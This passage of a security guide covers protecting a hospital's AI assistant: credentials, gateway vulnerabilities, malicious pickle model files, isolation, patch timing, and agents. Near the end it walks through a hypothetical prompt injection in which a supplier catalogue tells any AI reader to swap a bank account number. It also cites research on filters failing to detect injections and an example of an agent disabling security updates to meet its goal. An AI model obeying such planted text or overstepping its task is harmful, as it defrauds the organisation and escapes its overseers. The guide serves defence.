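The hospital can use the two-person control that NSA and its partners want when it releases new model files. One administrator requests the change and records the new file's fingerprint. A second, from the IT department, compares it with the fingerprint the developer published and approves the request if the two match. A small release program then copies the file into the model store. Neither administrator has permission to write to the store, so neither can install a file alone. The inference server still loads the weights by itself at start-up, with read-only access, so that restarting it doesn't require two people.

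One attacker can satisfy a rule that requires two people if he has stolen credentials from both. The company behind LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a software release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. In the week of the attack, it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had by then stolen tokens from two engineers. He started the release of a malicious version with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

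The device in the office was the better control because nobody can copy it over a network, but Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the restriction. The hospital should therefore require a touch of a security key for each approval, and changes to the approval rule should also require two people. Someone with full control of the model store's operating system could still bypass these controls, so at least one of the two approvers should not administer that machine.

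### What programs use instead of a second factor

The gateway calls the inference server thousands of times a day, so a person can't tap a security key each time. A second password wouldn't help, because the gateway would store both on the same machine, where an intruder would take them together. The security of a program's login therefore depends on how long its credential works, where it works and what it permits.

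| Credential | What the program presents | What a thief can do with a copy | What the deployer has to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | The same secret with every request | Use it until someone revokes it | A record of every key and its owner |
| Short-lived token | A pass that expires, for example after an hour | Use it until it expires | A service that issues tokens |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate, and proof of holding its private key | Pose as the program if he has the private key; nothing with the certificate alone | A service that issues and renews certificates |
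| Cloud workload identity | The cloud platform's confirmation of which program is calling, usually exchanged for a short-lived token | Use the token until it expires | Permissions for each program |

Static keys are the easiest to set up, and almost every product accepts them, but they keep working after everyone has forgotten them. The LiteLLM attacker got in with a master key that an employee had put in a public code repository on 27 May. The company removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and it still worked 136 days later, on 10 October.

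A token that lasts an hour would have been worthless by then. Short-lived tokens also help against faster thieves. The malicious LiteLLM release collected credentials from the machines that installed it, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins about four and a half hours after the upload, and many one-hour tokens would have expired before the attacker got to them. But an intruder who stays on the machine can request a new token whenever the old one expires. The program also needs some way to identify itself to the issuer, and if it uses a static key, the hospital still has a long-lived credential that can be stolen.

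In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key without sending the key. So someone who records the traffic or reads a log of requests gets nothing they can reuse, but an intruder with full control of the calling machine can usually copy the private key from it.

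Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret, because the cloud platform has a record of which program it started on which machine. Intruders then target the platform's service that issues credentials, as attackers did through the MLflow flaw. The hospital runs its servers in its own building, so it would have to set up an equivalent itself. A reasonable start for a team this small is to use mutual TLS between the gateway and the inference server and static keys elsewhere, with each key restricted to one job. Deciding where programs keep those keys is part of hardening the machines. AI agents also need their own identities.

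### How separate gateway keys limit the loss

Shriki explains that organisations use a gateway partly to enforce budgets in one place. The gateway issues a separate key to each team or application. If the purchasing department later builds a second tool, that tool gets its own key, and an administrator can cancel either tool's key without stopping the other tool.

Each key can have a daily spending cap. If the hospital's fallback to an outside provider costs one cent a question and staff ask 5,000 questions a day, a sensible cap is 50 dollars, which covers a full day on the fallback. A thief who uses the key for ten days before anyone notices could then cost the hospital about 500 dollars, or 550 if the cap resets at midnight and the ten days span eleven calendar dates. The total could be slightly higher if the gateway counts the cost only after each answer. Without a cap, the loss depends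 on how fast the provider answers the thief's questions.

The cap applies only to requests that pass through the gateway, so the hospital also needs a limit on its account with the provider, in case someone steals the provider's own key. The cap also limits only spending, which is a poor measure of some kinds of harm. If the stolen key also let a thief search the hospital's documents, he could read many of them for 50 dollars. He could also use up the day's allowance early in the morning and leave staff without the fallback.

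### Gateways that let strangers in as administrators

Team keys are pointless if outsiders can use the gateway's master key, which creates and cancels all the others. In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet, to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways and tried the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide on them. It worked on 294. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), 191 of those had no master key set and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still used the example.

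Whoever holds the master key can read every provider key on the gateway. In Wiz's tests, the key also led to the host machine's cloud credentials, although nobody has reported an attacker doing that to a real deployment. Operators could fix the problem by setting a long random key, without upgrading. The Hacker News notes that LiteLLM's security policy doesn't count a missing master key as a vulnerability, so deployers will not get a security notice about it.

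Wiz sells cloud security, but its test was simply whether a gateway accepted the key. The rate is harder to apply to today's gateways because a second scan in August found more than 85,000, most of which Wiz took for decoys or test systems. Some of the 294 may have been decoys too. The sample also includes only gateways that strangers can reach. A hospital's internal gateway might be better run, or its owners might have been even less careful with the key because they trusted the firewall.

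Bifrost, another open-source gateway, left the login for its management interface off by default. On 14 September 2026 JFrog, the security company that found the LMCache flaw, disclosed a critical flaw that let a caller without credentials run commands on the gateway's server and so reach the provider keys. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that the standalone program accepted management requests only from its own machine, while the official Docker image listened on all network interfaces. An operator who used the image and published the port would have exposed the management interface without changing a security setting.

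Version 2.1.0 refuses the dangerous request when the caller hasn't logged in. Version 2.0.0 isn't enough, because it fixed only an earlier flaw with the same cause, which JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes. Operators should upgrade and also turn on the management login, which could protect against future flaws in other functions. JFrog advises anyone who ran an exposed gateway without the login to assume an intruder got in and to replace the keys.

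Login checks can fail even when they are turned on. Shriki found that LiteLLM's separate check for connections to outside tools admitted callers with invalid keys and gave them a blank identity. CISA has since listed that flaw as one that attackers exploit. Limits on what each role may do can also fail. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that an account with LiteLLM's read-only role could change settings reserved for administrators, because the software never checked the role for that function. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes further flaws, all fixed by version 1.83.14, that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

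The makers have released fixes for these flaws, but a deployer can test any product for similar ones. Most teams check that the right key works. The hospital should also try each entry point with no key, with a wrong key, and with a valid key meant to have fewer rights, and repeat these tests after every upgrade.

### GPUStack's trust in local requests

GPUStack is an open-source program that runs models on a group of GPU machines, using vLLM or SGLang. Until version 2.2.0, it treated any request from its own machine as coming from the built-in administrator. Jack (2026) explains in *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* that this exposed installations with a reverse proxy on the same machine, which operators often add for encryption. The proxy forwards requests from the internet to GPUStack through its own connection over the loopback address, so GPUStack treated every visitor as an administrator.

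A caller could also get the same treatment by sending a label that falsely claimed a local origin. Some operators may have filtered out the label and thought they were safe, but the filter did not fix the first problem, because the operator's own proxy supplied the local address in that case.

*GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how an intruder with these administrator rights could manage users and models, read cloud provider secrets, run their own code, and create permanent keys that worked from anywhere. GPUStack's developers disclosed the flaw on 31 July 2026. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws 101 days later, on 9 November, and gave federal agencies until 12 November to deal with it.

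Upgrading fixes the flaw but doesn't cancel keys an intruder has already made. Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, therefore advises operators to look for accounts and keys they don't recognise, and to replace the cloud and worker secrets of any exposed server. Jack, whose company sells security monitoring, recommends version 2.2.2 instead of 2.2.0 because of a second flaw in GPUStack's single sign-on. Operators who can't upgrade immediately can change a setting so that local requests also need a login.

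The hospital has a filter between its gateway and its inference server, and the natural place to install it is on the inference server's machine. With the filter there, an old version of GPUStack would have treated every request from the gateway as an administrator's. A proxy can also protect a server. CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency team, warned of a flaw that let callers bypass vLLM's API key in versions before 0.22.0, but servers behind a standard reverse proxy weren't affected. A deployer has to know how the program behind a proxy treats the requests it receives, and can test this by sending a request through the proxy without logging in and checking whether the program treats it as an administrator's.

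### The hospital's access table

The hospital can now write down who and what may log in to each part of the assistant.

| Who or what | May do | Proof of identity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and other staff | Ask questions | Badge with a security key | Session ends after 15 minutes without use |
| Named editors | Change documents in indexed folders | Badge with a security key | Their own folders |
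| Informatics administrators | Configure the chat application, gateway and database | Separate account, security key, privileged workstation | Can't write to the model store |
| Two approvers, one from IT | Release a new model file | A touch of each person's security key | Both must approve |
| Outside maintenance company | Work on a named machine | Named accounts with security keys | IT opens access for one job and closes it the same day |
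| Chat application | Search documents | Read-only database key | One collection |
| Chat application | Send questions to the gateway | Team key | 50 dollars a day |
| Indexing job | Read indexed folders; update the database | File-share account; database key | Can't open other folders |
| Gateway | Send questions to the inference server | Certificate (mutual TLS) | No control functions |
| Gateway | Send questions to the outside provider | Provider's static key | Spending limit at the provider; off outside planned shutdowns |
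| Inference server | Load model files | Certificate (mutual TLS) | Read-only |
| Emergency administrator | Restore the system | Security key in a sealed envelope | Every use alerts the head of security |

Every request reaches the gateway under the chat application's key, so the gateway's log can't show which nurse asked a question. The chat application should send a staff identifier with each request for the gateway to record, but keep the identifier out of the text that may go to the outside provider.

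The table needs an owner and a review date because people change jobs. An editor who moved to another ward in March may still have access to her old folder in November.

### The usual ways round a strong login

An attacker who can't relay a security key will look for a login method that doesn't need one. If the hospital's page offers "send me a code instead", he can use a fake page to tell the user that the key isn't working and ask for the code. The hospital should turn off the weaker methods, starting with administrators.

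People will lose their keys, and the help desk will have to let them back in. An attacker can call, claim to be a nurse who left her badge on the bus, and give a date of birth found online. If that call is enough to register a new key, the strength of the original key doesn't matter. Giving each administrator two keys at the start avoids most calls about lost keys. For the rest, the help desk can require the employee to come in person with a manager who knows them. A nurse on a night shift can't wait for that, so she could get a temporary pass that lasts until morning and only lets her ask the system questions. The hospital should also notify people at their existing address whenever someone registers a new key in their name.

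At least one emergency account has to work without the staff login service, because if that service fails, administrators who depend on it can't log in to repair anything. Such accounts often have a simple password that several people remember from the last outage, and nobody checks the accounts between outages. The hospital could keep two, each with its own security key in a separate safe, and test them twice a year. Getting a key out of a safe at night is slow, but an administrator should very rarely need to do it.

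Shared keys cause trouble mainly when someone has to cancel one. If the chat application, a test script and a colleague's experiment all use the same gateway key, nobody knows what will break when it stops working, so delaying the cancellation seems safest. If each program has its own key, an administrator can create a replacement, move the program to it and cancel the old key in a few minutes. The informatics team should practise this when there is no emergency, and check that the old key no longer works.

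## Hardening the machines, model files and stored secrets

An attacker doesn't need a login if the hospital installs a model file that runs his code. The informatics team therefore has to check each file before it reaches the model store, and set up the servers so that an intruder who runs code on one of them gains as little as possible.

### From the download site to the model store

The hospital's staging machine is the separate zone where NSA and its partners want deployers to inspect new models. It should hold no keys or documents, and the team should wipe it after each inspection in case the model file did something unexpected.

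The team starts the inspection by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. But if the file and the published hash came from the same web page, an attacker who took over the page could have replaced both. A digital signature is harder to fake, because the developer makes it with a private key that doesn't have to be on the download site. The team checks the signature with the developer's public key, which it should have obtained earlier or from a source other than the download site. If the developer doesn't sign its models, the team can at least get the hash from a second source, such as another hospital that installed the same version.

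A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be unsafe because an attacker could have altered it before the developer signed it. The developer's signature also doesn't cover the smaller, converted copies of popular models that other people make and share. The hospital can convert the original itself or record that it trusts whoever made the copy.

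The agencies also want deployers to archive each release in a tamper-proof location and keep the encryption keys elsewhere. The hospital then has a known good version to return to if a new model causes trouble. A nightly job can recalculate the hashes of the files in the model store and raise an alarm if any hash has changed.

### Formats that hold data and formats that run code

Some file formats for model weights can contain instructions as well as numbers. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, distinguish data-based formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, from code-based ones, such as pickle, the Python format behind the LMCache flaw. A safetensors file lists the name and size of each of the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory.

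A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and the loading program carries them out in order. One instruction can import a function from a library on the machine, and a later one can call it with values from the file. A harmless model may use this to rebuild one of its layers, but a malicious one can import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of the attacker's choice. That command runs while the model is loading, with all the inference server's permissions.

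Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for models. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Some came from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so a rule that allows any file from a well-known developer would let the format in. Since more than 90% of the repositories had no pickle files, the hospital can probably refuse pickle files without losing much. If it needs a model that exists only as pickle, the team can load it in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, save the weights as safetensors and delete the machine.

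The inference server must follow the same rule. In July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described a weight-update function in the SGLang inference server that could fall back to unrestricted pickle loading. A hospital that accepted only safetensors files would still be at risk if an intruder could call that function and point it to a different repository.

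Data-based formats can also carry an attack if the program that reads them has a flaw. A GGUF file can include a chat template, a text pattern that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. SGLang's reranking function processed these templates without restricting what they could do, so CERT/CC warned that an attacker could build a model that ran code on the server. BeyondMachines' *Critical RCE Vulnerability in SGLang AI Framework via Malicious GGUF Models* advised operators not to load GGUF files from public repositories until a patch came out. Some repositories also include Python files, which the loading software runs if the operator has turned on an option to trust them, so the hospital should leave that option off.

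### What scanners for malicious models catch

NSA and its partners recommend scanners made for AI models "if and when available". Several now exist. Qin and colleagues tested three of them, along with their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless pickle models and 92 malicious ones:

| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
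| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | None |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | None |

The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could process. Of the 92 malicious files, ModelScan caught 76, passed seven as safe and couldn't process the other nine. None of the three older scanners could process a group of seven files designed to hide the harmful part from them. The hospital should therefore reject any file that a scanner can't process.

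The older scanners flag files mainly by the names of the functions they import. That causes false alarms, because the function getattr appears in harmless image-recognition models as well as in attacks. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 of the popular files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them. A team that sees alarms like these every week will probably start to ignore them.

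DITTO works out what a file would do with each function, without running it, and asks a language model whether the steps look like normal loading. Its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the malicious files, though most of these were harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

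*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one type of attack evaded scanners 63% of the time and also got past the restricted loader that PyTorch uses by default. DITTO takes its list of functions to ignore from that loader, so it may have the same weakness. Refusing pickle files is a better defence than scanning them.

These scanners look for code and don't examine what the model has learned. If someone has trained a model to give wrong advice about one disease, there is no code to find. The hospital should test every new model on a fixed set of questions with known answers before releasing it to staff. This would catch a model that is generally bad at infection control, but probably not one that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

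### Confining the inference server

The NSA and its partners advise running models inside "hardened containers or virtual machines". Virtual machines generally give stronger protection. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an intruder who exploits a kernel flaw can get out of one container and into the others. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder normally needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, to get out. The hypervisor also has fewer functions to attack than a shared kernel.

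GPUs make the difference larger. All the containers on a machine depend on the host's GPU driver, a large, complex program that runs with kernel privileges. When programs take turns on one GPU, any of them can also use up its memory and stop the others. Some data-centre GPUs prevent this by dividing themselves into partitions with separate memory and processing units. The safest arrangement is to give a whole GPU to one virtual machine, but then the expensive GPU is unused whenever that machine is idle.

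The choice should depend on who controls the programs. If the informatics team runs two models for the same staff, containers are enough. If a research group wants to run its own experimental code on the same hardware, the group should get a separate virtual machine with its own GPU.

The inference server should run without administrator rights. In a container, the root account often has the same identity as root on the host, so an intruder who escapes from the container may control the whole machine. Operators sometimes get a GPU working by turning on "privileged" mode, which gives the container nearly all the host's rights even though it needs access only to the GPU.

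The container's file system should be read-only, so that the server can't change its own program files. In the RAGFlow intrusion that Microsoft found, the attackers had altered the product's code to copy any new keys. A read-only file system should stop an intruder inside the container from doing this. The server will still need a small writable area for temporary files, but the team can block it from running programs stored there. An intruder can still work entirely in memory, but will lose access when the server restarts and have to break in again.

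No container in the AI system should have access to the control socket, the channel through which programs send commands to the container software. Anyone who can use it can start a new container with the host's entire disk attached, which gives them administrator control of the host. The intruders in the Kestra case used such a channel to read other programs' settings. Some monitoring tools are designed to use the socket. Attaching it as read-only doesn't remove the risk, because that setting protects the socket file from changes but doesn't stop anyone from sending commands through it.

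The hardware needs updates too. NSA and its partners ask deployers to follow the manufacturers' notices about GPUs, processors and memory, preferably in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a format that lets software match notices against a list of the organisation's equipment. Updating a GPU driver usually requires stopping the model, and the new driver may not work with the installed inference server. The hospital can do this during a planned shutdown, while the outside provider answers the questions. It should also update the server's management controller, a small built-in computer that can restart the machine or reinstall its operating system. The controller often has its own network port, which should be connected to the administrators' network.

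### Where programs keep their keys

Operators often supply keys to a program as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives the program when it starts. This keeps the keys out of the source code, but any code that runs inside the program can read all of them, and other programs that it starts normally receive copies. If a flaw lets an attacker run code in the hospital's gateway, a single command will list every key. Other programs running under the same user account can usually read the values too. The credential-stealing program that the InferD decoy recorded was written to read the environment variables of every process on the machine.

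Attackers can sometimes obtain secrets without running code. According to CERT/CC, SGLang had an information page that returned API keys to callers if the operator had set only an administrator's key.

Keys moved to an ordinary database can still be stolen. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM's login check, which inserted the caller's key directly into a database query. A caller could append another query to a fake key and receive the results. Sysdig, the security company Clark works for, recorded an attack of this kind in April. The attacker went straight to the three tables that held the gateway's own keys, the model providers' keys and the gateway's environment variables. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys afterwards.

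A secret store is a separate service that keeps keys encrypted and gives each one only to programs that prove their identity. The keys then don't appear in settings files, backups or container images, and an administrator can replace one in a single place. The store also records who asked for which key. Someone who copies the gateway's disk would get no provider key, but might get the credential the gateway uses to log in to the store. The store should therefore accept that credential only from the gateway's address.

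The gateway still has to hold the provider's key in memory while using it, and an intruder in the gateway can read it there. Many installations fetch keys from a store but then pass them to the program as environment variables, which loses some of the store's benefit. It's better for the gateway to request the key directly from the store. Programs should also remove keys from their logs, because more people can usually read the logs than the store.

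A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores keys and uses them internally, so that they never leave it. A program sends it data to sign or decrypt and gets back the result. An intruder who takes over the program can request signatures while he has access, but he can't copy the key and keep using it afterward. In the hospital, an HSM could protect the private key for the gateway's certificate, but not the provider's API key, because the gateway has to send that key with every request.

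### What encrypting the weights achieves

NSA and its partners want deployers to encrypt model weights, outputs and logs in storage and to keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM). They also mention possibly storing the weights in the HSM, but these devices are built to hold keys and don't have room for 140 gigabytes of weights. In practice, the deployer encrypts the weights with one key and has the HSM encrypt that key with another. When the inference server starts, it sends the encrypted key to the HSM for decryption, then uses the decrypted key to decrypt the weights.

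Encrypting the model file protects the weights if someone steals a disk or copies a backup. It also makes disposal easier, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. It doesn't protect the copy in a running server's memory. CERT/CC described two SGLang functions that let a caller transfer all the weights to another machine when the operator had set no API key. An attacker who used them would receive the decrypted weights.

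Since the model's original weights are public, the hospital should instead encrypt the document database, the logs of staff questions, and any weights the team has trained further on internal documents.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Most of these measures limit the damage from a flaw that somebody has already exploited. Patching removes the flaw, but attackers may get there first. Sysdig runs decoys to measure how soon attacks begin after a warning. It published three measurements for AI software in spring 2026, in Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), Clark's account of the LiteLLM flaw, and Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*:

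| Software | Warning in GitHub's general database | First attempt recorded | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, an inference server | 21 April, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| LiteLLM, a gateway | 24 April, 16:17 | 26 April, 04:24 | 36 hours 7 minutes |
| PraisonAI, a framework for agents | 11 May, 13:56 | 11 May, 17:40 | 3 hours 44 minutes |

A team that installs patches every Monday would wait three and a half days on average, longer than any of these intervals. The PraisonAI visitor only confirmed that the flaw was there, while the LMDeploy attacker spent eight minutes using the server's image loader to look for cloud credentials and internal databases. Sysdig found no public attack code for LMDeploy at the time, but the warning named the affected file and the missing check. Sysdig thinks AI models now help attackers turn such warnings into working attacks.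 That is plausible, though the recorded requests can't show how the attacker prepared them.

Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, and three cases are too few to give a typical figure. Attackers may also have tried other systems before they reached its decoys. However, the developers of LMDeploy and LiteLLM posted warnings on their project pages before GitHub listed them in its general database, about three days earlier for LMDeploy and almost four for LiteLLM. A deployer that followed those pages would have had three and a half days before the first recorded attempt on LMDeploy and more than five before the one on LiteLLM. Following these pages is free, so the hospital should do it for every component it runs.

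The position is worse across all kinds of software. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, so attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could lower it a lot. It still shows that fast patching can't be the only defence.

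### What to do before the patch is in place

When a warning about a software vulnerability arrives, the team first has to check whether it runs the affected version. Containers make this harder because each one includes its own copies of libraries, and updating the host doesn't update them. The team needs a list of the library versions inside every container, and has to replace a container to fix a library inside it.

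It can then block the vulnerable function. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggested a reverse proxy that removes image addresses from requests. The hospital's assistant handles only text, so the filter in front of the inference server can reject image addresses permanently. For LiteLLM, Clark suggested rejecting any key that contains quotation marks or database commands. An attacker may find a way around this filter, so it's suitable for only a few days.

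Sometimes a flaw becomes public with no patch expected soon. CERT/CC published six SGLang flaws on 30 July 2026 without a fix, having been unable to coordinate with the maintainers. It advised operators to keep the server away from untrusted networks, turn off unused functions and change a setting that makes SGLang use pickle for messages between its own processes. If the hospital couldn't block a dangerous function, the person accountable for the assistant's security could turn the assistant off until a fix arrived.

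Installing every new release immediately is also risky, as it was for the people who got the malicious version of LiteLLM in October that way. The hospital could wait a few days before installing routine releases, but install a security fix as soon as it has confirmed the version number in the developer's warning and tested the assistant. Taking a day or two to test is reasonable because the hospital's servers aren't open to the internet, so automated scans like those Sysdig recorded can't reach them directly. An organisation with an exposed server should close it off before testing.

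### Confidential computing and the NEAR AI intrusion

A deployer that rents machines also has to trust the cloud company, whose administrators could in principle read the machines' memory. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with a key that stays inside the chip, so neither the host's operating system nor its administrators can read it. Some GPUs extend this protection to the data they process. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software it started, which the deployer can check before sending data. This process is called attestation.

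NEAR AI, a company that sells access to open models, offers this protection as a "confidential" mode. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang on 8 November 2026 and ran code on one of the company's inference servers. From there, the intruder reached other parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded the account details of about 100 users from a system behind a chat product the company had already retired. The intruder also got into 18 customers' AI agents on an older deployment without confidential computing, and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two other customers' API keys were in logs the intruder could read.

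That day the intruder could also have read the requests on the server he had taken over, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't say whether he did. He wouldn't have needed to break the encryption, because SGLang has to process questions in readable form and his code was running alongside it inside the protected environment. Attestation wouldn't have alerted customers either, because the server had started the correct software. NEAR AI publishes its code so that anyone can verify what is running, but that verification doesn't rule out a serious flaw in the software.

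NEAR AI ended all active sessions, replaced its credentials, took the old chat product offline and installed a fix on every inference server. It published its account a day after the intrusion, so later findings could change the details. The company doesn't identify the flaw or explain how the intruder got from one server to the others. It reported the flaw to SGLang's developers, so it may have had no patch to install beforehand. The flaw could be one of many already published. CERT/CC alone had published at least eight SGLang flaws in 2026, including one in a backup feature that accepted pickle data from the network without a login.

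Patching might not have prevented the break-in, but the company could have reduced the loss by shutting down a retired product and an older deployment, or by cutting them off from the inference servers. Most of the confirmed thefts came from those two systems. The two API keys should not have been in the logs.

The hospital would gain little from confidential computing, because it owns the host that the technology protects against. The hospital might still want the technology as a defence against a dishonest administrator or the outside maintenance company. A developer that entrusts secret weights to a deployer has more to gain, because it can release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is running approved software. The deployer's administrators then can't read the weights from memory, although an attacker who finds a flaw in the approved software still could.

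## Limiting AI agents that act inside the network

The hospital's assistant only answers questions, so a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. An AI agent is a program that connects a model to tools that may read mail, place orders or run code, so it can act without waiting for anybody.

The agent program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a proposed call, which gives a tool's name and the values to use, such as a product number and a quantity. The agent program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes another call or writes a final answer. On the network, an agent is a program with an account and permissions, like the nightly indexing job, but its next action depends on text that may come from people who have no login.

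Suppose the purchasing department wants an agent to reorder routine supplies. The informatics team lets it search the document database and gives it an account in the purchasing system with the rights of a purchasing clerk, who can place orders and edit suppliers' records.

### From a supplier's catalogue to a changed bank account

A thief takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends the hospital a new catalogue of wound dressings. In tiny print, he has added a passage telling any AI model that reads it to replace the supplier's bank account number with his own. This prompt injection could cross the hospital's boundaries as follows:

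| What happens | Boundary crossed | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A named editor saves the catalogue in an indexed folder | Internet to file share | The editor may add files, and the file contains no malware |
| The nightly job copies the catalogue | File share to document database | The job may read that folder |
| A clerk asks the agent to reorder dressings, and the search returns the passage | Document database to model's input | The clerk has logged in and may search |
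| The model proposes a call that changes the account number | Model's output to agent program | The tool exists and the call has the right format |
| The agent program sends the change | Agent to purchasing system | The firewall allows the connection, and the agent's account may edit the record |

Every login and firewall rule worked as intended. Restricting the folder to named editors didn't help, because the editor had no reason to distrust a regular supplier. The harm comes when the agent program uses the hospital's authority to act on the model's output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which an attacker starts an action that runs with the user's rights.

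Developers cannot reliably make a model ignore instructions in the documents it reads, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They can fully fix SQL injection, the kind of database flaw that exposed LiteLLM's keys, because a program can send its query and the caller's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, so an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give it less weight. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder but may never stop them completely.

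Filters that look for malicious text have limits too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority to act that the user hadn't given. Two filters from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. The emails contained none of the stock phrases that such filters learn to recognise, so the filters may still catch cruder attacks. Some attacks use false data instead of instructions, which leaves no instruction for a filter to find. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that these attacks could make widely used agents take unintended actions.

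### The May 2026 guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the Five Eyes guidance on agents, published in May 2026. The directorate, which includes Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote it with the other authors of the 2024 guidance, except the FBI. The agencies describe five kinds of risk:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.
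- Design and configuration risks include weak separation between agents and permissions that the system checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools, which can spread one agent's error to others that rely on its output.
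- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused a mistake.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Appendix A lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. The design items include strong authentication, encryption, an isolated environment, request rate limits, and access limited to the resources, operations and times a job needs. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and programs should check that messages are intact and recent. The development items include managing supplier risk, threat modelling, rehearsing incident response, and using only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts.

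The hospital needs most of these measures anyway, so the appendix is a fair test of readiness. A deployer whose programs still share one permanent key isn't ready for an agent. But the agencies don't rank the items or explain how to confirm that each is in place. A small team would also struggle to work out what to build for "detection of deception indicators". In October, the US standards institute NIST joined CISA and NSA in listing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

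### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when installing the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments through carefully worded requests. These actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, so the owner is slow to notice.

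Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority can induce to misuse its own legitimate authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy if, on a user's behalf, it uses a resource that it is permitted to use but the user is not. For example, an agent with access to the personnel database might look up everyone's salary for an employee who doesn't have access.

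The agent's owner can prevent this by limiting the agent to what the employee may do. That wouldn't protect the hospital from the catalogue, because the clerk may edit suppliers' records, even though the thief who wrote the passage may not. David C recommends a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that had read the catalogue could then do nothing in the hospital's purchasing system, because the supplier has no rights there.

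Under this rule, a single agent couldn't both read catalogues and place orders, so the hospital could divide the job. One agent would read the catalogue and pass on only the product number, price and pack size. A second would place the order without receiving the catalogue's text. A program would have to check the format of each value, since a free-text field for notes could pass the thief's text to the second agent.

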